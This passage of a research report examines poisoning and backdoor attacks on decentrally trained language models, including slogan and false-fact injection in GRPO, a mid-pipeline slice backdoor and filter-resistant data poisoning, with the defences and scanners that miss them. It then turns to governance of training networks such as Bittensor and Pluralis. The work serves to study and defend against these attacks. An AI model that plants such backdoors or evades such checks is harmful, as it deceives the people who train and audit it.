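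Replaying a node's work reveals whether the node swapped the prescribed text for its own. It does not detect poison in the prescribed text, and it is impossible when nodes train on private data.

### Poisoned answers in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, nodes can share text instead of weights, which needs far less traffic. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, studied a common method called GRPO. Nodes write several answers to each problem and send them to one another. Each node then grades every answer with a simple rule, which gives 1 if the format and final result are right and 0 otherwise. It compares each reward r with the group's mean μ and standard deviation σ:

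$$A = \frac{r - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely.

The weakness is that every word of an answer gets the same A. Suppose four answers earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each correct answer has A = +1. If one of the correct answers opens with an irrelevant slogan, the slogan gets the same +1 as the working.

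In the main experiments, one node in four was hostile, and the models had 1.5 billion parameters. They trained on school maths problems or on coding tasks. Success reached 100% in as few as 50 rounds of training. Blagoev and colleagues tested four attacks and two defences:

| What the attacker taught | Result without a defence | Probability check | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A slogan in maths answers | In almost all honest nodes' answers | Stopped it | Stopped it |
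| That 2 and 2 make 5 | About 90% success | Did not stop it | Success until round 50, then the models unlearned it |
| Use of a code library the attacker could control | Over 50% success | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| Needlessly long but correct answers | Length more than doubled | Did not stop it | Did not stop it |

The probability check requires all nodes to hold the same model. A node runs each incoming answer through its own copy and checks that every token is among the 50 most probable at that point. The false sum passes because "5" is a fairly probable token after "2 + 2 =". The long answers pass because the shared model wrote them.

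The judge is a separate model with 14 billion parameters. It checks each answer, and any answer it labels malicious receives zero reward. It accepted only about 75% of a set of high-quality honest solutions, so some good work is lost. A judge with 32 billion parameters accepted 96% of them, but it also accepted 37% of the answers containing the slogan, compared with about 4% for the smaller judge. Blagoev and colleagues suspect that larger models focus more on the task and so miss irrelevant additions.

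Only the long answers got past both defences. A length limit would contain them, but the right limit depends on the task. Filtering out answers with unusual rewards would be a mistake, because early in training the model learns from its few lucky successes.

Exact replay could be a stronger defence. Anyone can regenerate a node's answer word for word if all nodes hold the same model, publish their random seeds and use reproducible arithmetic such as Gensyn's RepOps. Blagoev and colleagues did not build this, and they did not test attackers who adapt to the defences, for instance by writing text that manipulates the judge.

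### When a node holds only some of the layers

*Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, 2026) showed that a node in the middle of a sliced model can plant a specific behaviour, even though it receives neither the text that goes in nor the answer that comes out. The researchers cut a model with 1 billion parameters into four slices and fine-tuned it on conversations about finance. An attacker controlled the one node that held the second slice. The attacker knew the starting model and where the cuts were, prepared a change to that slice in advance, and added it gradually.

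When the prompt contained the trigger, the model handled 6% of dangerous requests safely, down from 80%. The loss on finance text barely changed. Safety training afterwards weakened the backdoor, which still worked on about 60% of dangerous requests.

Ersoy and colleagues didn't test any defences, and their experiment used only one copy of each slice. In a network like Pluralis-8B, averaging with honest copies of the slice would dilute the change, but the experiment doesn't show by how much.

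SENTINEL's verifiers monitor the messages between slices to stop nodes from disrupting training, which is a different problem from preventing backdoors. Dolatabadi and colleagues proved that undetected nodes can pull training only a limited distance from a point where the loss has levelled off, but a model at such a point can still carry a backdoor.

### Neighbours that test each other's behaviour

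The defences with the best results test what an update makes the model do. Biswas and colleagues studied 16 nodes that fine-tuned models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on private data without a server. Each node exchanged adapters (small sets of added weights) with three neighbours. One attacker trained its adapter to refuse any request containing a trigger. Without a defence, its neighbours refused 48% to 63% of such requests on average, although they had never trained on a poisoned example.

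In their defence, CHORUS, each node runs two tests on every adapter it receives:

- The node shows the adapter an example of a refusal and then asks a similar question. A backdoored adapter copies the refusal more readily than a clean one, even if the node doesn't know the attacker's trigger. All the nodes that received the adapter vote on the result.
- The nodes collect phrases that the adapter tends to produce and measure how much more probable each phrase becomes after they show it as an example. The probability rises a lot in a clean adapter, to which the phrase is new. It hardly moves in a backdoored one, which has already learned the phrase.

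Each test alone missed 8% to 10% of the attacker's updates in the main setting, but together they missed none. The attack's success rate fell to at most 2.2%, and the nodes rejected at most 4.7% of honest adapters. However, training took three to four times as long. CHORUS also needs an honest majority in every neighbourhood, and it checks only for refusals, so detecting a backdoor that inserted faulty code would need different tests.

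*Your Neighbors Know* (2026) describes ARGUS, an earlier defence of this type. Biswas and colleagues explain that ARGUS works on images, where a node can search for the trigger by adjusting pixels, and that text has no equivalent to this search.

### Before training: choosing and assigning the data

Publishing the dataset lets other nodes rerun the training, but the data may already contain poisoned samples, and a larger dataset doesn't necessarily make them less effective. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that the success of a backdoor in pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, depends mainly on the number of poisoned samples and much less on their share of the dataset.

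Filters may not catch poisoned data either. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told a language model to favour a target, such as the United Kingdom, while it wrote short answers to everyday questions. They deleted every answer that mentioned the target or showed any detectable liking for it. Models trained on the remaining answers still came to favour the target.

The attack still worked against 11 defences that filter or rewrite data. A judge told exactly how the attack worked removed at most 5.8% of the samples. After that filtering, GPT-4.1 named the United Kingdom as its favourite in 56% of test questions, compared with 50% when the researchers instead deleted a random tenth of the data. Having another model paraphrase every answer reduced the figure only to 44%.

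Most of these datasets contained only poisoned answers, and the effect depended on the share of answers that were poisoned, unlike in the pretraining result. Phantom Transfer is therefore a greater danger to a small fine-tuning dataset from one supplier than to a trillion tokens from many sources.

Assigning data at random prevents attackers from choosing their material. In *Hail to the Thief*, the false-sum attack worked only if the attacker could choose which problems to answer, and its success hardly fell when there were fewer hostile nodes. The slogan attack, tested with all nodes answering the same problems, failed when the share of hostile nodes was very low.

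A network can also assign slices at random, so that hostile nodes can't gather on one. Dolatabadi and colleagues give a condition for this. With p slices, d copies of each and b hostile nodes, every slice has an honest majority with probability at least 1 − ε if

$$b \le \frac{dp}{2} - p\sqrt{\frac{d}{2}\ln\frac{p}{\varepsilon}}$$

With 16 slices, 100 copies of each and ε = 5%, the network can tolerate 528 hostile nodes out of 1,600. With eight copies of each slice, as in their main tests, the right-hand side of the formula is negative, so it provides no guarantee.

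### During and after training: testing checkpoints

A network can test its saved checkpoints for hidden behaviour, but early tests may miss it. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes models whose pretraining data was 0.1% poisoned. They never showed the planted behaviour on ordinary prompts. In one test of a 4-billion-parameter model, the trigger worked 1.1% of the time after pretraining and 16.2% after fine-tuning.

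Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) introduced a scanner for models with published weights. It prompts the model to generate text freely, since the output may include a trigger the model memorised. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, but it may miss triggers that vary with context. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with a backdoored model that generated 512 texts freely, only one of which was related to the backdoor.

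Other methods examine the weights. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models without running the models, though the method did worse against backdoors built to evade it. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, identified four of five backdoored models, but the scanner labelled the fifth and all 17 clean models "suspicious". An auditor can use such a scanner to decide which models to examine first, but not to clear a model for release.

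*Lazare, veni foras* (2026) reports that the language model Opus 5.5 audited 114 tampered checkpoints and called 47 of them clean. A detector built to look for the marks that this type of tampering leaves in the weights caught 91% and wrongly flagged 9.7% of clean checkpoints. If 10 of a network's 1,000 checkpoints had a backdoor, such a detector would raise about 9 true alarms and 96 false ones, and someone would have to investigate them all.

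### After a discovery: tracing and undoing the update

Tracing a backdoor to its source requires records from before anyone suspected a problem. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) notes that methods for tracing poison in federated learning typically assume that someone stored the gradients during training. At Covenant-72B's compression rate, one update takes about 2 gigabytes, so storing all the selected updates would take about 2.3 terabytes a day, which need not be an obstacle. If each node signs its updates, it can't later deny sending them, but a signature identifies only a cryptographic key, whose owner may hold many others or have left the network. A stake deters such an attacker only if it stays locked for as long as it might take to discover a backdoor.

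Once auditors know the trigger, they can try it on older checkpoints to see when the behaviour began. They should look further back than the first visible sign, because in one of Biswas and colleagues' undefended runs, the attack's success rate stayed near normal for about ten rounds before climbing above 50%.

Subtracting the bad update doesn't undo the damage, because honest nodes computed all their later updates from the altered model. The safest remedy is to return to an earlier checkpoint and train again without the attacker. If the backdoor entered 30 days ago, that discards 30 days of everyone's computing. FedRecover, a method cited in *SMTFL* (2025), instead uses stored history to repair a poisoned model. Specialised retraining can also weaken a backdoor even if the network doesn't know the trigger, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*,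 but only under the conditions researchers have tested.

### Does openness remove the risk?

In *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, Long points out that companies keep their data and training methods secret, so users can't know whether someone has poisoned a model. Long argues that in a decentralised network the design, data, algorithms and any alterations are all public, "removing this entire risk category".

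Openness helps because outsiders can search published data for poison, and exact replay can show which texts a model learned from. But Draganov and colleagues' judge had the whole dataset and a full description of the attack, and still couldn't remove the poison. In *Hail to the Thief*, every node could read every poisoned answer, and the honest nodes still learned from them.

The claim that all alterations are known is even weaker. The hostile node in Ersoy and colleagues' experiment changed its slice outside the published procedure. Publishing the procedure does not reveal such a change, and someone would have to replay the node's work to find it. Long also co-authored the SENTINEL paper, which in March 2026 still listed backdoors as an open threat to decentralised training.

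The unextractable models that Long proposes would make auditing harder too. Outsiders could still query such a model through the network, but they couldn't examine its complete weights, which Khilar's and Tanveer's methods require.

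## By what rules could participants decide how a shared model is trained?

People have to choose the training plan that auditors can check nodes against. For an ordinary model, a company's managers choose it. The members of a decentralised network need to agree on rules for making such decisions, preferably before their first serious dispute.

### What members have to decide

A training run involves at least eight kinds of decision. Software can make some of them once members have agreed on a rule, but others depend on events nobody foresaw.

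| Decision | What members can fix in code beforehand | What still needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Tests the finished model should pass | What the model is for |
| Data | The list of documents and their order | Whether to drop text that turns out to be poisoned |
| Design | Number of weights, number of local steps | What to change if learning stalls |
| Who may join | Minimum hardware, size of deposit | Whether an unusual node is hostile or just has unusual data |
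| Rewards | The payment formula | Whether nodes are gaming it |
| Software changes | How many approvals a change needs | Whether the change is safe |
| Emergency action | An automatic pause if the loss jumps | Whether to resume, go back to a checkpoint or stop for good |
| Release | A test score the model must reach first | Whether the model is too dangerous to release |

Covenant-72B's organisers held the learning rate constant for longer because too few nodes had joined. They might have coded that response in advance, for instance by tying the schedule to the amount of text processed. It would have been much harder to automate cutting the shared model's step size when progress stalled, because bad data, a software fault or an attack can also cause a stall, and each needs a different response.

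Decisions like these can't wait for a long vote. A training round of Covenant-72B took about 21 minutes, so a week-long vote would have spanned about 480 rounds. Members can instead vote on limits beforehand and let a few engineers act within them. For example, members might allow any step size between 0.5 and 1 and require a vote for anything outside that range.

### Who gets how many votes?

Suppose ten hobbyists, a data-centre company and an investor disagree about which data to train the model on. The hobbyists together supply 40% of the computing power and own 10% of the network's coins. The company supplies the other 60% of the computing power and owns 20% of the coins. The investor supplies no computing power but owns the remaining 70% of the coins.

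If everyone has one vote, the hobbyists win by ten votes to two. If votes are given in proportion to computing power, the company wins, and if they are given in proportion to coins, the investor wins. Another rule could multiply each participant's coins by the number of months they lock them up. If the hobbyists lock theirs for 24 months, the company for 6 and the investor for 1, the hobbyists win again, with 240 of 430 votes.

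**One vote per person** suits decisions about a model's purpose and release, since owning more chips doesn't make anyone a better judge of what the model should be for. But the network has to check that each voter is a different person, or one owner can vote many times through fake accounts, known as Sybil identities. *New Online Communities* (2023) uses machine learning to look for such identities in anonymous voting records. Equal votes also let people who contribute nothing outvote those who pay for the chips and electricity, who can then withdraw their machines.

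**Votes by stake** need no identity check, since splitting coins between accounts gains no extra votes. At best, voters take care because a bad decision lowers the value of their own coins. But anyone rich enough can buy control, and a voter may care more about next month's coin price than about the model. *Strategic Vote Timing in Online Elections With Public Tallies* (2024) cites a study of organisations governed by token votes, in which some people held tokens only for the length of a single vote.

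**Allocating votes by computing contributed** would give control to the people who do the training. In *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, Long proposes fractional ownership, in which each contributor receives a share of the model in proportion to the computing they supplied. Long expects contributors to avoid training models that nobody will want, because computing costs money. Long sets out no voting rule, but expects owners to govern the model together and accepts that larger contributors will have more influence.

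Members earn their shares during training, but someone has to choose the model's purpose, data and design before training starts. Long also wants the shares to be transferable so that other people can pay to use the model. If votes come with the shares, an investor can buy votes, and the system becomes voting by stake.

If votes are allocated by computing power, a few large companies could join and gain a majority. Long argues that shared ownership protects against misuse because many participants would have to agree to a harmful change, but three companies that supplied 60% of the computing could approve one by themselves. Allocating votes this way also requires reliable checks of who did the work, since a node that faked its training would gain votes as well as money.

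A network could give **more votes for longer locks**, so that people who agree not to sell their coins for longer have more say, since they will have to live with the result. interBTC's *Democracy* describes a blockchain system that borrowed this rule from Curve, a currency exchange run by software. The rule makes it harder to buy coins, vote and then sell, but it favours people who can afford to tie up their money. A node owner who has to sell coins each month to pay for electricity would have few votes, however much training the node did.

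**Councils** can study technical questions that thousands of voters would never read about. Wood (2022) explains in *Polkadot OpenGov* that Polkadot, another blockchain network, began with a mixture of systems. A technical committee managed the timing of upgrades, an elected council handled spending and settings, and general votes settled everything else. Those general votes gave long-term holders extra influence. An elected council still reflects how voting power is distributed, so if a few large holders dominate the election, they choose the council. If the council is appointed instead, whoever makes the appointments has control.

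**An expert veto** lets specialists block a change but not impose one. It is most useful when voters stand to profit from a mistake, for instance if auditors find a backdoor in a model that coin holders are eager to sell. But experts can also block an urgent repair, and the members still have to agree on who counts as an expert.

A network can use different rules for different decisions. Participants could decide the model's purpose by equal vote and its design by votes weighted by the computing power each contributes. A small committee could choose the settings during a training run, and safety specialists could have the power to block a release.

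### How token votes work in practice

Most of the evidence on voting by stake comes from decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs. Members of a DAO vote with tokens, and software on a blockchain carries out the results. *Future of Algorithmic Organization* (2024) counts more than 13,000 DAOs, with 11.1 million token holders and $24.5 billion in their treasuries.

A few voters often decide the outcome of votes in decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs). *An Empirical Analysis of User Engagement on DAOs* (2024) examined every vote in four large financial DAOs: Aave, Compound, Lido and Uniswap. Voting power was highly concentrated in all four, and in many cases the three largest voters could decide the result if they agreed. *New Online Communities* cites a study of five DAOs in which turnout was 1.77%, the largest voter held 35% of the voting power, and the top three held 63%.

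Insiders can also decide votes. *The Governance of Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2023) studied the influence of contributors such as owners and developers. According to *Strategic Vote Timing in Online Elections With Public Tallies*, these contributors held most of the voting power in 7.5% of cases and had decided at least one proposal in 20.4%. However, the 2023 paper notes earlier findings that people with enough votes to change a result rarely use them. Large holders therefore don't always control daily decisions, but the other members depend on their restraint.

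One study found that fewer people voted when blockchain fees were high, so making voting free may raise turnout. Many DAOs let members delegate their votes to someone more active, but *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) explains that much of the power then gathers in a few delegates. Tally, a website where members choose delegates, lets them sort delegates by existing voting power but offers little help in finding one who shares their views. *Future of Algorithmic Organization* found that, across 100 DAOs, power was less concentrated where participation was wider. This is a correlation, so people may also vote more when a few large holders don't already control the result.

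Who writes the ballot also matters. *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (2026) found that votes were systematically related to the ballot author's own choice and to an option's position on the ballot.

Most of these studies cover organisations that do not train models. Members of a training network might take more interest in its decisions, but questions about training are more technical, and stake in Bittensor is about as concentrated as voting power in these DAOs.

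### Bittensor's two-stage plan

Bittensor has published a detailed plan for a system of councils covering changes to the blockchain's own software and other privileged operations. The owner of each subnet would still set the rules for any training there.

Learn Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026) describes the steps:

1. One of up to 20 appointed proposers submits a change.
2. Three people, called the Triumvirate, have seven days to vote. The change needs two approvals, and it fails if two members reject it or time runs out.
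3. Up to 32 reviewers can then vote during a delay that starts at 24 hours. Objections lengthen it to as much as 48 hours.
4. If at least 75% of reviewers approve, the change takes effect in the next block, the next batch of entries on the blockchain. If at least 51% object, they cancel it. Otherwise it takes effect when the delay ends.

The percentages count all eligible reviewers, whether or not they vote. The developer l0r1s (2025) explains in *Governance* that the software records the list of reviewers when voting opens and uses it as the "threshold denominator" throughout. With 32 reviewers, it takes 24 votes to speed a change up and 17 to cancel one, since 51% of 32 is 16.32.

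The reviewers come from two groups of 16, so even if everyone in one group objected to a change, they would be one vote short of cancelling it. But the same account can hold a seat in both groups. If one account did, there would be only 31 reviewers and 16 objections would be enough, so either group could cancel a change alone.

A proposal fails if the Triumvirate does nothing, but once approved, it passes unless enough reviewers object. One proposer and two Triumvirate members could therefore change the software if nobody else reacted within 24 hours. If only 20 of the 32 reviewers were available in time, 17 of them would have to object to block the proposal.

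Under the earlier system, a change failed unless more than half of the Senate, a group of leading validators, approved it, according to Bittensor's *Governance* (2024). Bittensor's *Governance* states that the Senate no longer exists and that the network currently has no on-chain voting. Passing changes by default stops absent reviewers from blocking needed repairs, but it leaves opponents little time to organise. In February 2026, TAO Daily's *Church of Rao Calls for Broader Community Input as Bittensor Redesigns On-Chain* reported that an earlier draft gave them even less time, with an initial delay of only one hour.

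That draft also left open how to handle emergencies. Under the published plan, a repair can take effect almost at once, but only if two Triumvirate members and 24 reviewers respond quickly.

### Who gets a seat, and who doesn't

One group of reviewers, the Building collective, consists of the 16 subnet owners whose subnets have the highest token prices, averaged over time, excluding subnets less than 180 days old. The other, the Economic collective, consists of the 16 registered validators with the most stake, averaged over time. Both groups change every 60 days, but if fewer than 16 accounts qualify, the old members stay.

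Averaging makes it harder to buy a seat just before a selection, but the seats still go to the most successful and richest participants. Validators who copied other validators' scores may also have gathered a lot of stake, which TAO Daily listed as an unresolved problem in February. Each main account can hold only one Building seat, but an owner with several main accounts could hold several seats.

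Proposers and Triumvirate members get their seats through the same privileged process that the plan would govern. Once the plan is in force, the Triumvirate would vote on its own replacements, and only existing proposers could suggest new ones. The February draft planned to add elections to the Triumvirate at a later stage, and had the Opentensor Foundation, the organisation behind Bittensor, controlling most of the proposers' accounts. By June, Taostats' *Governance* (2026) described the proposers as 20 community members to whom anyone else would have to pitch ideas.

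The plan gives no seats to the nodes that do the training, to small coin holders, or to people who only use the models. With 128 subnets in March 2026, at most one owner in eight could sit in the Building collective.

Some participants can express a view in free, non-binding polls run by Taostats, a company that publishes Bittensor data. Anyone with holdings worth at least 1 TAO can start a poll. Votes depend on average holdings over 30 days, so buying coins just before a vote adds little influence.

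The plan also isn't in force. In May, Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves promised on-chain governance by the summer, according to TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor's Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet*. Developers merged the code into a development version in June. Bittensor's *Network upgrades, in order*, which runs to October 2026, does not list a launch, and a small group still holds the administrator key. Even after launch, the second stage would add no check until the review seats were filled.

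### Conviction: voting out a subnet's owner

Bittensor has put a narrower reform into effect. Until 2026, members of a subnet couldn't replace an owner who abandoned it. After Covenant AI left the network in April, Steeves proposed a measure called conviction, based on how much of the subnet's own token, alpha, people lock up and for how long. Under his proposal, the person with the most support could take over the subnet. TAO Daily's *Bittensor Community Presses Const on the Conviction Upgrade. Here Are His Answers* describes the original proposal, which changed considerably before Bittensor adopted it.

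| | Proposal, April 2026 | Rules since August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of lock | Set in advance, probably up to about a year | Half the tokens unlock after 90 days, or none until the holder chooses to start unlocking |
| Growth of conviction | Highest halfway through the lock | With gradual unlocking, peaks at 58% of the original amount after about 71 days; otherwise keeps rising towards the full amount |
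| Moving locked tokens | Forbidden | Allowed if the recipient accepts the lock |
| Which subnets | Those about a year old or more, starting with Covenant AI's three | Any that are at least a year old |

The takeover rule came in stages. In May, locking was only a public signal of support. In July, challengers became able to win ownership, as *The V431 Upgrade* (Arbos, 2026) announced. A takeover was possible once the total conviction on a subnet, across all candidates, reached 10% of the subnet's alpha. The candidate with the most conviction then won.

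This rule had a flaw, because an owner's locks counted toward the 10% a challenger needed. Suppose a subnet has 6 million eligible tokens, so the threshold is 600,000. The owner, Alice, has conviction of 250,000, and an unrelated validator has 50,000. Bob could take over with 300,000, or 5% of the eligible tokens, because the three amounts add up to 600,000 and his is the largest. If Alice had locked nothing, he would have needed 550,000.

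In August, Bittensor changed the test. One candidate must now have more than 18% of the eligible alpha alone, as well as more conviction than anyone else. Bittensor's *Conviction locks* gives an example with the same 6 million tokens, which makes the new threshold 1.08 million. Bob locks 1.2 million and doesn't start unlocking them. If he locks m tokens, his conviction after t days is

$$c = m\left(1 - e^{-t/\tau}\right)$$

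where τ is currently about 43 days. Bob passes 1.08 million, 90% of his locked amount, after about 100 days.

Alice has an advantage because locks in favour of the current owner count in full immediately, so she can watch Bob's total rise and respond at the last moment. With 250,000 already locked, she and her supporters need just over 950,000 more to stay ahead of him permanently.

When Steeves presented the idea, the main worry was that a rich attacker could seize a subnet and wreck it. Steeves replied that other holders would sell first, leaving the attacker with locked tokens that were losing value. Validators could also refuse to support the new owner. These risks should deter an attacker who wants a profit, but not one willing to lose money. The deterrent would weaken further if the attacker could bet on the token's price falling, and the May roadmap included a way to do that.

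The threshold is also a share of the tokens, not a fixed sum of money, so a subnet costs less to take over when its tokens are cheap. One owner quoted in TAO Daily's *Bittensor subnet owners on conviction* feared that taking over a low-value subnet might cost less than registering a new one.

Conviction's biggest limitation for training is that it decides only who owns the subnet. Members can't use it to reject a dataset or change the learning rate, except by threatening to replace the owner. It is also slow. INTELLECT-1 took 42 days to train, so a similar run could start and finish before Bob's challenge succeeded, and the owner of a new subnet can't be replaced this way for a year. *BIT-8008* (Teixeira, 2026), a separate draft from April, proposed giving votes on a subnet's governance to people who lock alpha.

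### People who are affected but own nothing

A model can affect people who own no coins or chips, such as its users, the people whose writing it was trained on, and the victims of anyone who misuses it. Votes weighted by stake or computing power don't account for their losses. If releasing a model would earn coin holders $10 million but lead to $100 million of fraud against other people, holders who cared only about money would vote to release it.

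Long proposes letting more people become owners. Countries too small to train a large model alone could contribute computing power to a shared one, and their governments and citizens would gain part ownership and a say in its design. This would help countries with spare chips, but people who contribute nothing would still have no vote. Conviction locks and Taostats' polls also exclude them, because both require tokens.

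Participants can also protect outsiders without giving them votes. BigScience, a volunteer project that trained the language model BLOOM, did this with a collectively written licence that forbids certain harmful uses.

Under a rule of one vote per person, outsiders could vote too, but the network would have to decide who is eligible. A model on the internet might affect almost anyone, and an open online vote would favour whichever group organised best. The network could instead choose a panel by lot and pay its members to study the question, though someone would have to run the selection fairly and raise the money.

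A network could also reserve council seats for outsiders, but they would have little power without a suitable voting threshold. If Bittensor added 16 public members to its 32 reviewers, cancelling a change would take 25 objections instead of 17, so the public members would need nine of the other reviewers to join them. A separate rule could let any nine of the 16 block a release on their own, but coin holders and node owners would first have to accept that rule.

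## Who controls the networks that exist?

A vote on how to train a model has little effect if one company runs the servers that training depends on and can ignore the result. In each of the four runs compared below, the organiser kept at least one function that the other participants couldn't do without.

### Central functions in four runs

The fourth column covers INTELLECT-2, the 2025 run in which strangers' machines generated practice answers for Prime Intellect's model. The table omits Gensyn's Open-1B because Gensyn rented and controlled all the machines that trained it.

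| Function | Covenant-72B | Psyche Consilience | Pluralis-8B | INTELLECT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admits nodes | Open to anyone with the hardware | The organiser's whitelist | Pluralis | Open to anyone, but only to write answers |
| Scores work | A validator | Members chosen as witnesses confirm who took part | Pluralis' monitoring, plus checks each node runs on itself | Prime Intellect's trusted validators |
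| Combines updates | Every node, using updates the validator selected | Every node | Pluralis' nodes | Prime Intellect's cluster |
| Stores files | Cloudflare, in participants' own accounts | Some members save copies of the model | Pluralis' cloud storage | Prime Intellect |
| Changes software | Covenant AI for training; holders of Bittensor's administrator key for the blockchain | Nous Research | Pluralis | Prime Intellect |
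| Can end the run | Covenant AI | Unclear | Pluralis | Prime Intellect |

Covenant-72B distributed the averaging more widely than its other functions. Every node calculated the average itself, so nobody could pass off a false one. But the validator decided which updates went into the average, and Lidin and colleagues prepared the training text and changed the schedule during the run. Every participant also had to store its updates with Cloudflare, which had no part in the project but could have interrupted the run by closing accounts.

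Psyche's coordinator is a contract on the Solana blockchain, so it doesn't depend on a company's server staying online. However, a Solana contract's developers can keep a key that lets them replace its code. Who can end a Psyche run therefore depends on whether anyone still holds such a key.

### Pluralis-8B: many contributors, one operator

Pluralis Research kept control of all six functions in Pluralis-8B, although it calls the run open and permissionless. It trained the 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens over 40 days in May and June 2026. Outsiders contributed 330 nodes, mostly with consumer graphics cards, and these joined 669 times and left 607 times. The run took about 3.1 × 10²² arithmetic operations (FLOP).

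The run went well technically. It processed 4.2 tokens for every trillion operations its chips could theoretically perform, which was 63% of the efficiency of a comparable model trained on H100s in a data centre. When many contributors left at once around step 40,000, the loss rose but recovered within a few thousand steps. Avraham and colleagues also trained a reference model on one cluster with the same compression. Its loss was slightly lower, but they ran it for only 27,000 steps, compared with 60,000 for Pluralis-8B.

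Every node needed approval from the Authorizer, a single program that Pluralis operated. It required at least 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, 80 gigabytes of ordinary memory, a download speed of 200 megabits a second and a network delay of at most 80 milliseconds. It also checked that the node was running unmodified software and assigned it a slice of the model to hold. Each admitted node received a signed credential, which other nodes could verify without contacting Pluralis. Credentials expired soon after they were issued, so Pluralis could expel a node by not renewing its credential.

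Contributors could take part only for as long as Pluralis allowed. The company admitted at most about 60 outside nodes at a time, and of the 612 internet addresses that sent requests to join, 404 never got in. It had good reason to set a limit, because each arrival disrupts the directory that nodes use to find one another.

Only Pluralis' own nodes averaged the weights. Contributors sent in their values and received the result. If a node disappeared while averaging, all the others would have to keep their old values for its portion, so Pluralis gave the job to machines with reliable connections. Contributors therefore had to trust the average they received. The published procedure includes nothing like the zero test in Gorbunov and colleagues' protocol, which lets every node check whether the averaging was honest.

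Pluralis also had to trust the contributors. Its nodes calculated an ordinary weighted average, so the run relied on the Authorizer to keep out altered software. A network without such a gatekeeper would need a robust aggregation rule.

Pluralis could have assembled the whole model by joining its seven slices, although according to the paper's abstract "no single party ever possesses the full weights" of a model trained this way. That is true of the contributors, who could hold only the five middle slices. Pluralis's own nodes did all the training for the first 5,000 steps, so they held all seven. Afterwards the company kept eight nodes on the first slice, 16 on the last and four on each slice in between. Its nodes also saved checkpoints to its cloud storage every 500 steps, and contributors downloaded their starting weights from there.

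Pluralis supplied much of the computing as well. Early in the run, before many contributors had joined, the Pluralis dashboard showed the company's share at 92%. During the busiest period, the first and last slices, which only Pluralis could hold, accounted for 30% of the total computing power, according to figures from Avraham and colleagues. If the company's 20 nodes on the middle slices had the same chips, its total share was about 56%.

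The company also decided when to stop. It had planned the learning rate for 154,900 steps but finished the run after about 60,000.

Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run "was not decentralized" and describe a protocol without central orchestration as their goal. Their next run, a test in September 2026 called Pluralis-13B, moved partly towards that goal. According to Pluralis' *What is Agora?*, its nodes passed activations directly to one another, whereas in Pluralis-8B activations had gone through "centralized trainers". But Pluralis-13B also moved away from the goal by adding a Metadata Store, which Pluralis' *Training Architecture* calls "a central service", to hold the records that nodes use to coordinate. In Pluralis-8B, the nodes had kept these records among themselves, and lookups became nine to ten times slower when contributors joined, which may be why Pluralis centralised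 the records.

### Covenant AI leaves Bittensor

Pluralis had no public dispute with its contributors, so its powers were largely untested. Bittensor's co-founder, however, had a dispute with the network's best-known training team.

Jacob Steeves, a former Google engineer, started Bittensor in 2019, according to Fortune (2025). Covenant AI ran three of its subnets, Templar, Basilica and Grail, and trained Covenant-72B on Templar. The model drew attention to the whole network, and Unchained credits it with a 90% rise in the price of TAO in March 2026.

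On 9 April, Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, announced that the company was leaving Bittensor. Three people managed the key that approved network upgrades, which Bittensor presented as shared governance. Dare called it "decentralization theatre" and said that Steeves really controlled the group and made changes whenever he liked. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Dare also accused Steeves of punishing Covenant AI in four ways. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) describes the response Steeves gave the next day.

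| Dare's charge | Steeves's reply | What is established |
|---|---|---|
| Steeves suspended emissions, the new currency paid to Covenant AI's subnets | He has no power to do so, but he sold some of the subnets' tokens, which affects emissions as any sale does | He sold tokens; the size of the effect is unclear |
| He took away the team's control of its own chat channels | He stopped Dare from deleting criticism for a time, then restored the ability | He had power over the channel and used it |
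| He shut down infrastructure that Covenant AI relied on | He didn't know what this meant | Neither account |
| He timed large token sales to put pressure on the company | The sales were small, under 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams | He sold tokens; the two sides dispute the size and the motive |
| He controls the three-person group | No reply | The group could change the network; his control over it is an allegation |

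The first charge partly depends on what "suspend" means. Steeves said he had no privileges beyond those of an ordinary TAO holder, and that he sold because the three subnets weren't running and were destroying nearly all their rewards. An ordinary holder can lower a subnet's emissions by selling its tokens. But a co-founder's sales may persuade other people to sell, and Steeves conceded that he couldn't avoid being visible. The holders of the administrator key could have changed the emission rules through a software upgrade, but the published evidence doesn't show that they did so to punish Covenant AI.

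A website called Tao Papers appeared on the day of Dare's announcement with documents it attributed to whistleblowers. According to Unchained, the site's main claim is that 38 of the network's 41 upgrades between 2023 and 2026 were proposed, first signed and deployed from Steeves's infrastructure. The other two signers allegedly approved them within minutes and without public discussion. If these claims are accurate, they are strong evidence that Steeves led the work, but weaker evidence that he controlled the other signers, who might have reviewed the changes privately beforehand.

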